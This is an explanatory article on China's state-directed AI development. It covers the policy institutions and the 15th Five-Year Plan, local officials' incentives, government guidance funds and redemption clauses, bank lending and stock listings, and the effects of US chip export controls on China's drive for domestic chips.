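# State-directed AI development in China: computing power, industrial policy and the pace of progress

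## Who directs AI policy in China, and with what tools

In state-directed AI development in China, the Chinese Communist Party and the government, from the national level down to single cities, try to shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how the rest of the economy uses it. The state pays for some of the work, owns some of the firms and data centres, sets rules for the rest and orders its own offices to use AI. Private companies build most of the leading models, so "directed" is a less precise term than it seems.

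AI models run on computing power (or "compute"), the processing capacity of specialised chips working together in data centres. Training is the long, expensive process of creating a model from data. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to requests. Frontier models are the most capable in the world at a given time, and training one takes a great deal of computing power in one place. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, so a factory or a city government can use a strong model without training its own.

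Officials measure national computing capacity in EFLOPS, each a billion billion calculations per second. A vice minister put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). Such totals can be compared only when their numerical precision is known, because chips perform low-precision calculations much faster.

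### The institutions

The Communist Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, and its top leadership body, the Politburo, set the direction of AI policy, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into government policy. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi covered tools as well as goals, listing intellectual property rules, taxation, government procurement and computing infrastructure, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) for the research organisation RAND, traces how Xi has moved power upwards. In 2018 the leadership upgraded several central "leading groups" to Party commissions with permanent offices. In 2023 it added a Central Science and Technology Commission and a Central Financial Commission, which sit above the ministries.

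The ministries and agencies divide the daily work:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), created in 2003, is the central planning body. It promotes the AI+ initiative, the national policy of spreading AI through industry, public services and government, and backs pilot bases where companies test applications.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), created in 2008, regulates industry and telecoms. It writes plans for single sectors and oversees technical standards and computing infrastructure.
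- The National Data Administration handles datasets, data labelling and the circulation of data between organisations, as its deputy planning head explained in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).
- SASAC, the commission that supervises the enterprises owned by the central government, acts for the state as owner. It can instruct companies such as China Mobile where a ministry might have to persuade.

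The lead agency for AI has changed more than once. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) write that the science ministry led from 2017 and the internet regulator from 2020, and that the NDRC took on a growing coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. One of their clues is the order of signatures on the 2023 rules for generative AI, which matters in Chinese ministries because budgets and careers depend on it. The NDRC signed second, after the internet regulator and ahead of five other bodies.

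Provinces and cities have their own development commissions and industry departments, with names that match those of the national bodies. DiPippo and colleagues point out that these offices answer mainly to the local government and only secondarily to Beijing.

### From the 2017 plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 set the goal of making China a global leader in AI by 2030. Provinces and cities responded with AI strategies, research parks and subsidies, competing to become national hubs. According to Singer and Sheehan, the plan created few new financial mechanisms and mainly directed existing government venture funds toward AI. They also report that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The plan came out in July 2017, so it can explain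 at most part of that increase.

Between 2020 and 2022 the leadership turned to controlling technology companies through antitrust fines and rules on recommendation algorithms. Leaders then returned to promoting growth because of ChatGPT, a weak economy and new American export controls on chips. Regulators also softened their draft rules for generative AI after Chinese scholars and companies objected. Official confidence returned in early 2025 after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones of the time.

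AI+ dates from this period. As late as July 2025, Singer and Sheehan described it as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that gave no ministry a specific job. The State Council made it more specific a month later with an action plan that included adoption targets. Ministries then wrote their own plans. The education ministry's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (CSET, 2026) cites the State Council document as part of its basis.

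The national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The plan has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and another on AI+, which covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, governance and international cooperation.

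Word counts are weak evidence of commitment, though. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in the DigiChina forum, treats today's five-year plans as high-level guidance that leaves the means flexible. The plan's text supports this view. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, binding targets cover matters such as public services, ecology and security, and officials must divide up responsibility for meeting them. For industrial development, the state promises only a favourable environment. Most AI goals seem to fall into this second category.

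### Frontier progress and the spread of use

Progress in frontier models means that China's best systems are catching up with or passing the best elsewhere, while adoption means that more firms, offices and households are doing something useful with AI, whatever its quality. A country can do well at one without the other, so the evidence for each must be considered separately.

Caixin reported that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models on one widely used index in March 2026. The index ranks leading models and does not measure AI use in factories. *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (Xinhua, 2026) gives an NDRC figure for the spread of use, a penetration rate above 80 percent in key industries. That figure deserves caution because "penetration" is not defined, and could cover both a plant that inspects every part with AI and one that has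 bought a chatbot licence.

Progress at the frontier does not automatically lead to wider use of AI. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that the main obstacles to large-scale adoption in manufacturing are strict data and reliability requirements, differences between production lines, and cost, rather than the models themselves. If Yang is right, a better frontier model would help most factories only a little. Frontier development and adoption can also compete for chips, because a processor answering office workers' requests is not available for a training run.

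Analysts disagree about which goal Beijing puts first. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, contrasts China's focus on diffusion with the American pursuit of superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues instead that the Party treats frontier breakthroughs and diffusion as inseparable, each advancing the other. The plan gives more weight to diffusion but still supports frontier work. AI+ has a whole chapter and a detailed list of projects, while a commitment to explore "pathways towards general AI" takes up part of one sentence. The plan also provides for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, the sort of facility that frontier training needs.

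### Five channels of policy

DiPippo and colleagues give the most complete account of these policy tools. They sort Chinese industrial and technology policy into five channels containing 18 instruments, and compare how each worked before and after Xi took power in 2012.

| Channel | Instruments | Direction under Xi |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | Subsidies, tax breaks, research support, government procurement, talent programmes | More selective subsidies; a larger role for tax breaks |
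| Financial | State equity, targeted credit, capital markets | Rapid growth of state investment funds, then tighter central control |
| Real economy | Cheap land, energy and other inputs; industrial parks; trade and foreign investment rules | Discounts aimed at priority sectors |
| Party and firms | Advantages for state-owned enterprises; Party cells, small state shareholdings and regulation; official labels for favoured private firms | Deeper Party presence inside companies |
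| Overseas | Belt and Road projects, lending, industrial parks abroad, technical standards | Smaller, more targeted projects; a more active part in setting standards |

Computing power matters more to AI than almost any other input, but it has no row of its own because support for it falls under several rows. A computing voucher, which repays part of what a company spends on renting capacity, is a subsidy, while cheap electricity for a data centre belongs with the inputs.

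The channels also overlap. A single sector may receive tax breaks, state equity and cheap land at once, which speeds up its growth but makes it very hard to tell which instrument was responsible. Local budgets tightened after 2021, and DiPippo and colleagues see the state moving from direct spending towards mandates, which shift the cost of a policy onto banks, firms and institutions. They leave open whether this is more efficient or merely creates unfunded obligations.

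### From a signal in Beijing to a project in a city

The policy process begins when the central government names a sector. On Monday 19 October 2026 a State Council meeting called for application-driven innovation under AI+. The next day MIIT published a plan for the software industry. Its goals for 2028 are AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies and 100 flagship AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) reported both steps. The one-day gap suggests that the ministry had already drafted its plan before the meeting.

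Provinces then write matching plans. The 15th Five-Year Plan requires each province to submit its development plan to the central planners for alignment, and to guide its cities and counties. Chongqing has issued its own five-year plan for AI, with embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical machine, such as a robot) among its priorities. Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, responded to the AI+ signal by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027, with the industry centred on Shenyang and Dalian.

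In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used a language model to read three million government documents from 2000 to 2022. They found that cities tend to pick the sectors that governments above them have picked. Provincial and city choices became more closely linked from about 2013. The cities that follow most closely are those in less developed regions and those whose leaders face strong political competition.

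Career incentives explain much of local leaders' choice of AI projects. The Party moves these leaders often from post to post, and visible economic activity still counts heavily towards promotion. A data centre or robot park can open within one posting, while long-term research may benefit only a successor. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) tracked policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that adoption of a policy drops by about 40 percent once the official who started it leaves. Fang and colleagues report that incoming leaders often target the same sectors as they did in their previous post.

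The criteria for promotion have also changed. Luo and colleagues estimate that before 2013, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative than average had promotion prospects about 8 percent better. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and quick, thorough compliance with central orders brought a similar reward. The safe response to a central call for AI is therefore for an ambitious official to start an AI project, whether or not the area has engineers or customers for it.

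Both datasets end before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so applying these results to AI requires some inference. But Singer and Sheehan describe the same behaviour in 2025, when indebted local governments and state-owned enterprises hurried to deploy DeepSeek's models, partly to attract investment and look competent.

At the end of the chain, companies in a targeted sector receive more subsidies, bigger tax deductions and easier finance. Fang and colleagues find that more firms enter as a result and that productivity rises, but only briefly. Local governments tend to start with subsidies and cheap land, then shift towards research, skills and procurement as the industry matures. By then, neighbouring cities have often chosen the same industry. The study links this imitation to duplication, overcapacity and local protectionism, and finds that cities copying a pioneer's sectors often gain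 nothing or do worse.

At a conference on urban development in July 2025, Xi complained that new projects always involved the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. The *People's Daily* put the remarks on its front page, and Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) relayed them. But the provinces had chosen industries that Beijing itself had named, under a promotion system that had come to reward obedience.

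As a partial answer, the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for officials to hold a "correct view of political achievements" and promises assessments that differ from place to place. It also calls for "orderly" construction of computing infrastructure. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, interprets this as the central government reclaiming authority over where data centres go. Earlier attempts give little reason for optimism. Xi had already added broader measures of performance, but DiPippo and colleagues judge that these have so far had limited effect on careers.

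### How far "centralised" fits

China's policy system is fairly centralised at the top but much less so below. According to DiPippo and colleagues, coordination is strong when the leadership sets an agenda and weaker when the agenda is carried out. Luo and colleagues report that about 80 percent of new policy ideas between 2004 and 2020 first appeared at local level, and that nearly a quarter of those later went national. Central bodies issued only 13 percent of the industrial policy documents that Fang and colleagues identified. Local governments are less independent than that share implies, however, because a city notice that merely repeats a provincial one still counts as local.

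Policymaking has become more centralised. Since 2013 local governments have become twice as likely to copy central directives word for word, and Luo and colleagues think this has harmed the country. Industrial policies from above match local industry and private investment 18 to 22 percent less well than other policies. Their example is wind farms in provinces with little wind. Leaving everything to local governments also has drawbacks, because cities learn less from each other when their leaders compete for promotion. Luo and colleagues still estimate that the harms of centralising are more than four times its benefits.

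The word also misleads because the state leaves AI, like other fast-moving fields, to private firms. It keeps its own enterprises in upstream, capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries, and steers the private firms through incentives, official labels and political oversight. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its success seems to have surprised China's leaders. A chapter of the 15th Five-Year Plan promises companies a larger part in national decisions on technology and leading firms more freedom to choose technical routes in state-backed projects. In the DigiChina forum, Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents, reads the chapter as a tacit admission that discoveries in state laboratories still fail to reach the companies that could use them. The plan also promises firms more access to state research data, and Murphy asks who will decide which companies get it.

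## How state money reaches AI companies

As budgets tightened in the early 2020s, Chinese governments cut back on cash grants and bought more shares in young technology companies. Unlike grant money, the proceeds from selling these shares can be invested again. Some provinces now convert grants into investments. *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金* (Yao, 2026) describes Fujian's second fund for this purpose, which has 1 billion yuan for very young companies.

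Much of the money passes through government guidance funds, state-sponsored investment funds meant to draw other capital into sectors the state favours.

### How a guidance fund works

In a typical fund, a ministry, province or city puts in the first money and names the sectors to invest in. State-owned enterprises, banks and private investors add more. All these contributors are called limited partners. A professional manager, the general partner, picks the companies, negotiates the price and eventually sells the shares. Many guidance funds work through smaller sub-funds, each with its own manager and outside investors, so that public money can attract more capital at every level.

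In theory, the limited partners leave decisions to the manager. Leia Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* drew on interviews with investors and start-up employees in China and found that state limited partners are more hands-on than most Western ones. Some make the manager clear every decision with them, and some veto companies or choose them outright.

Guangzhou's fund for industry-specific AI models has typical terms. According to Yicai Global's *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, the city may supply at most 35 percent of the money, and the city and its districts together at most 40 percent, so at least 60 percent must come from other sources. The fund will start with three sub-funds of between 500 million and 3 billion yuan, and it must return at least 4 percent a year. Guangzhou's government-owned firms already run more than 500 funds, nearly 200 of them with AI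 as a main target.

A fund gets its money back by selling its shares, usually on a stock exchange after the company lists, to a later investor, or back to the company. This can take years, and even a listing does not guarantee a profit. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2017, led a 600-million-yuan funding round for the speech-recognition company Unisound in July 2018. Unisound listed in Hong Kong seven years later. By October 2026, 36 of the fund's companies had listed, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), which tallies the AI investments of three national investors.

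Wang reports that 2,178 of these funds, across all sectors, had 7.7 trillion yuan in committed capital at the end of 2024, or 6.44 trillion without infrastructure partnerships. Committed capital is money that contributors have promised but not necessarily paid. They register the amount when they create the fund and pay it in later as the manager finds investments, if they can still afford to. The China Internet Investment Fund, for example, planned for 100 billion yuan and has 30.1 billion paid in.

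DiPippo and colleagues give a higher total of more than 13 trillion yuan by 2025, with about half of it invested. One year of growth can hardly explain the difference, so the two figures probably count different things. Many funds also fell short of their plans. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study of 1,849 guidance funds in which only 26 percent had reached their target size by 2021, and only about a third had made any investment. Many local governments had counted on land sales to finance their funds, but that income collapsed along with the property market.

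### Why the state became the main investor

Before state money came to dominate, foreign venture capital firms funded much of the first generation of Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Deals with a foreign investor fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. Tension with the United States drove much of this decline, and many venture firms split off or shrank their Chinese operations before American limits on outbound investment took effect in January 2025.

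Domestic private investors could not fill the gap, partly because of Beijing's decisions. New rules in 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had supplied much of their money. Beijing's campaign against technology companies, which began in 2021, made the sector riskier, and the ride-hailing company DiDi had to leave the New York stock exchange. American threats to delist Chinese companies over auditing made a New York listing still less likely. Venture fundraising in 2024 fell to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of new contributions from limited partners.

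Other counts give different figures but also show a large state share. *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, puts the share at 81 percent in 2025, up from 65 percent in 2019. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) uses another data provider's figures and reports more than 90 percent in 2025. Part of the rise comes from other investors leaving, which increases the state's share even if the state invests no more than before. But Boullenois and colleagues think public money also crowded out private investors.

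This weakens the original idea of a guidance fund. If the state supplies four-fifths of new contributions, most of the "other capital" a fund attracts is also public. A city may raise money from a state bank and a provincial enterprise and report that it has multiplied its own, even though no private investor has judged the companies worth investing in.

### What the two national funds have bought

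In January 2025 MIIT and the finance ministry set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund, with 60.06 billion yuan and a planned life of 13 years. According to Zhang (2025), an MIIT official described it as national "patient capital" that would invest early and in small companies. Little of the money was new, because the third phase of the state's chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, supplied 60 billion yuan as the only limited partner.

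MIIT has never published a list of the fund's investments. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) identified three disclosed direct investments, all in leading model developers. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion into the video-generation company Kling AI, and joined a funding round for Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot.

Sina's October 2026 tally of company registry records found about 16 investments, including stakes in the cybersecurity firm Chaitin and the robot maker Deep Robotics. Known payments after 21 months came to about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund, and DeepSeek and Kling accounted for more than 40 percent of that amount. The true total may be higher because many deals have no disclosed price.

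The fund is supposed to make small, early investments, but Kling and DeepSeek were already large, established companies when it bought in. It paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 percent of Kling, which implies that the whole company is worth more than 120 billion yuan. DeepSeek's round valued it at 350 billion yuan. Some of the fund's smaller purchases fit its mandate better. In July 2026 it bought into Aijie Kexin, a Beijing chip designer less than three years old, according to National Business Daily's *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026). In November it became a shareholder in Shenzhen's Shiyuan Technology, according to Sina's *国家人工智能产业基金等入股识渊科技* (2026).

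The national fund is also small compared with total AI financing. Beijing's AI sector raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than 30 percent of the national total, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That implies roughly 300 billion yuan nationwide over the same period. City funds may well matter more to most companies than the national one. Moonshot's shareholders now include state funds from Beijing and Shanghai, according to Cheng's *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (2026). In October, state-backed investors in Hangzhou put hundreds of millions of yuan into Kai-Fu Lee's model company 01.AI, as TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reported.

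The other national fund covers more than AI. The NDRC and the finance ministry launched a venture capital guidance fund in 2025 with 100 billion yuan from the central budget. It is meant to grow to about a trillion yuan over 20 years, with money from local governments, state enterprises, financial institutions and private investors. It has three tiers. A national fund company invests in three regional funds, for Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. The regional funds invest in sub-funds, more than 600 of them under current plans, and the sub-funds buy shares in start-ups.

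By mid-2026, the northern fund had reached the stage of choosing sub-fund managers. At an event in Tianjin, the investment manager CICC Capital reached outline agreements with nine of them, including Northern Light Venture Capital (Yao, 2026, *一周产业基金｜京津冀基金与九只子基金达成合作意向，多地跨区域产业基金相继设立*). These managers still have to raise the rest of their sub-funds from other investors, and then find companies at the seed or start-up stage to invest in.

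Suppose one of these sub-funds pays 10 million yuan for shares in a Tianjin robotics start-up, and the regional fund supplied 30 percent of the sub-fund's money. The regional fund's part of the investment is then 3 million yuan. Yao puts each of the three regional funds at more than 50 billion yuan, so the central budget's 100 billion can cover at most about two-thirds of their total. If it covers the same share of each fund, at most about 2 million of the start-up's 10 million yuan comes from the central budget. The rest comes from other contributors, who have their own reasons for investing.

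The northern fund can also buy shares in companies directly, without a sub-fund. Wang counts more than 25 deals by the three regional funds so far, in chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals and AI, among other sectors.

### How long-term money becomes short-term

The national funds can nominally wait 13 to 20 years for a return, but Wang argues that by the time their money reaches a company, the investors often want results in three to five years. DiPippo and colleagues put the typical life of a guidance fund at six or seven years, while many companies in difficult technologies need 12 to 15.

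Local officials are one cause, since they change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. They often attach a reinvestment condition (*fantou*), which requires a company to bring business or capital to the place that funded it. The company may have to open a local office or plant when it would rather hire researchers elsewhere. Many local funds must also invest within their own borders, even where there are few good companies to invest in. Shenyang's new 1-billion-yuan AI fund, for example, concentrates on robots and industrial uses of AI that suit the city's existing manufacturers. That is sensible for Shenyang, but a national investor looking for the best robotics company might start its search elsewhere.

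Private managers add their own deadlines. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, according to Wang. If the company misses a listing deadline or a revenue or valuation target, the investor can make it buy back the shares with interest. The founder is also personally liable in about two-thirds of cases.

If an investor pays 100 million yuan for a tenth of a start-up and the company misses its listing deadline after five years, a redemption clause with an assumed 8 percent annual compound interest would require the company to repay 100 million × 1.08⁵, or about 147 million yuan. If the company is by then worth only 500 million yuan, an ordinary shareholder's tenth would be worth 50 million, half the original investment. The investor with the clause could demand almost three times as much, or 29 percent of the company's value, when the company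 is least able to pay.

More than half of local guidance funds have used such arrangements, which DiPippo and colleagues describe as disguised loans. The description seems fair, because venture capital investors are supposed to absorb many failures in return for a few large successes, and here the founder absorbs much of the failure. Some investors have pursued founders' homes and savings, and founders who cannot pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court has added to the pressure to act quickly by giving investors six months to use the right once a company misses its target. A manager who waits may lose the claim, or find that another investor has already taken the cash.

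Beijing knows about most of these problems. In January 2025 the State Council told officials to stop judging funds on a single project or year, and allowed managers who had followed the rules to escape liability for losses. A year later four ministries published lists of what guidance funds may and may not buy, and introduced annual evaluations. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether any of this has improved investment. The two reforms also conflict, because annual evaluations give managers good reason to avoid risky companies. Return floors like Guangzhou's 4 percent also discourage risk-taking.

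### Bank loans and stock listings

Banks are still by far the largest source of outside finance for Chinese companies, and Beijing has pushed them towards technology. The central bank offers commercial banks cheap loans on condition that they lend to firms in chosen fields. Its quota for science and technology rose from 200 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.2 trillion in early 2026, which Boullenois and colleagues say equals about 8 percent of new corporate lending. Paul Triolo reports in the DigiChina forum that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 percent.

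Loans suit data-centre operators better than laboratories developing new models. An operator with signed customers can pay interest every month, but a laboratory that may spend three years on a model nobody buys cannot, and the bank would gain nothing extra if the model succeeded. DiPippo and colleagues find that Chinese bank credit works best for expanding capacity and buying equipment, and often favours established firms. Cheap lending therefore probably does more for the spread of AI than for frontier research.

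Regulators have tried to get round this by letting banks' investment subsidiaries buy shares. In Shenzhen, the Bank of Communications' investment subsidiary has joined a city investor and a district government in a ten-year fund for technologies that include AI and robotics. The fund's target is 2 billion yuan, with 600 million in the first instalment.

AI companies can raise money on the stock market, and a listing lets their earlier investors sell their shares. Shanghai's STAR Market, which opened in 2019, accepts companies that are not yet profitable, including many AI developers. But regulators tightened approvals in 2023 and 2024 to steady share prices, and mainland listings fell from 313 to about 100 in a year. A start-up could therefore miss the listing deadline in its redemption clause because of a state regulator's decision and still have to repay a state investor.

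Regulators resumed approving listings in 2025 and gave priority to strategic industries. The AI chip designers Moore Threads and Biren and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax all listed in Shanghai or Hong Kong around the turn of 2026. Hong Kong companies raised more than three times as much from new listings in 2025 as in the year before. A listing removes much of the pressure described above. Regulators still decide which mainland companies go first, so Beijing's choice of industries affects when investors can sell their shares as well as which companies get funded.

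### Waste as the price of an industry

Some Chinese investors see a bubble in the AI market, and compare it to a children's game in which players pass a flower around until a drum stops. They point out that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years. That number is hard to interpret because it must be based on a much looser definition of an AI company than MIIT's count, which found only about 6,600 existing companies in June 2026.

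Wang accepts that the system wastes capital but argues that this is how Chinese industrial policy builds industries. Once local funds and private investors crowd into a favoured sector, too many companies make nearly the same product, prices drop and most fail. The survivors have low costs and dense supplier networks, and they badly need customers abroad.

Electric vehicles are the main precedent. Subsidies and tax breaks helped about 500 electric-vehicle ventures start up in China between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, compared with Tesla's 1.64 million, and its exports passed a million vehicles. Wang sees AI following a similar path. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them almost identical. Competition cut the price of using them by more than 90 percent, and use on public clouds in the first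 half of 2025 was nearly five times the total for 2024. Wang calls the system "remarkably effective" as a way of industrialising a technology.

The argument works well for the spread of AI, since cheap models help users whether or not investors recover their money. It works less well for the frontier, where progress depends on concentrating scarce chips. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush of models "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". It is also unclear how much state funds contributed to the price war, since Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all took part and each could pay for its models out of other businesses.

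The comparison with cars also has weaknesses. BYD, the boom's best-known winner, was not one of its start-ups. It began making cars in 2003, although competition from the start-ups may have forced it to cut costs. A car sold abroad also brings in revenue, while a download of an open-weight model earns its developer nothing. Chinese models accounted for about 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2026. This shows that they are widely used, but it is little help in judging whether the industry can pay for itself.

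Boullenois and colleagues worry more about the cost to everyone else. Industrial profit margins are at their lowest in at least a decade, and companies in several advanced sectors, including software and computer hardware, have slowed their research spending because they cannot afford it. If state funds keep too many competitors in business, the best companies may have less profit to spend on their own research.

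The redemption clauses also weaken the defence of waste. An industry can learn a great deal from 400 failed companies if the people who ran them go on to start or join better ones, but that will be difficult for a founder who owes 147 million yuan and is on a debtor blacklist.

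## Replacing foreign AI chips with Chinese ones

Even a Chinese AI company with plenty of state money cannot freely buy the chips it wants. Before 2023, the American company Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's market for AI chips. In 2025, Chinese suppliers had 41 percent, and Huawei's Ascend chips made up about half of their sales. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave these figures in testimony to the US Congress. American export controls and Chinese industrial policy both pushed buyers toward Chinese chips, so the shift alone is poor evidence of how well either works.

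### The American controls at the end of 2026

The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips. It also kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. In 2022 and 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

Washington relaxed some of its export controls in January 2026, allowing Nvidia to apply for licences to sell the H200, a powerful chip from an earlier generation, to individual Chinese customers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China had to enter the United States first and incur a 25 percent tariff. American officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

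In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the American export-control agency, told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler also pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that these shipments had stopped, but did not say why or whether they would resume.

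Until November, the controls also had a loophole. Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries could not freely buy advanced chips, but they could rent them (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). A company in Beijing could train a model on someone else's Nvidia servers in Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators also suspect it of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

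A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, knowing that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Officials will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so an online shop can still rent chips abroad to suggest products, but a laboratory training a language model probably cannot without a licence.

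Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's calculations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each value. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, which is low given that American companies run data centres with hundreds of thousands. Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the threshold, because officials add up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network.

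The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. It also makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of the agency's claims about earlier rental deals contestable. Congress may add further restrictions. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and senators have proposed tracking chips and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

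Nvidia had already begun to restrict rentals itself. It told partners abroad to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of its newer B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. Alibaba warned investors that the American rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

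### How Beijing promotes domestic chips

The Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, got most of its original money from the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank. Wang puts its three phases at 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, almost 690 billion in total. The third phase alone is close to the 52.7 billion dollars that the United States set aside for its chip industry.

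The first phase backed the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, and equipment and materials suppliers such as NAURA and Piotech. An Ascend chip depends on all these kinds of supplier, and a foreign government can stop production by cutting off any one of them. The third phase is meant to expand production of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although about a sixth of its money is set aside for the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

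The fund began eight years before the main American chip controls, so Beijing already wanted a domestic industry. Chan argues that the controls turned a long-standing ambition into an urgent national effort. The results vary by product. Chinese companies now design competitive AI chips for some uses, and SMIC has begun testing a domestic machine for an older kind of lithography, the process that prints circuits. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype machine for EUV, a newer kind, but commercial use is probably years away.

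Subsidising domestic chips does little good if customers keep choosing Nvidia, so officials have also restricted what companies may buy. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules, the *Financial Times* reported. Officials have reportedly gone further for public projects, requiring that 80 percent of the technology in the national computing network be domestic.

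Beijing chose to license imports of the H200 rather than ban them outright. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August 2026. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, American licences are understood to allow each approved company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these must stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The restriction to sites abroad looks like a compromise that lets companies use Nvidia chips without making the mainland's data centres depend on them. The new American rule on overseas data centres puts that compromise in doubt.

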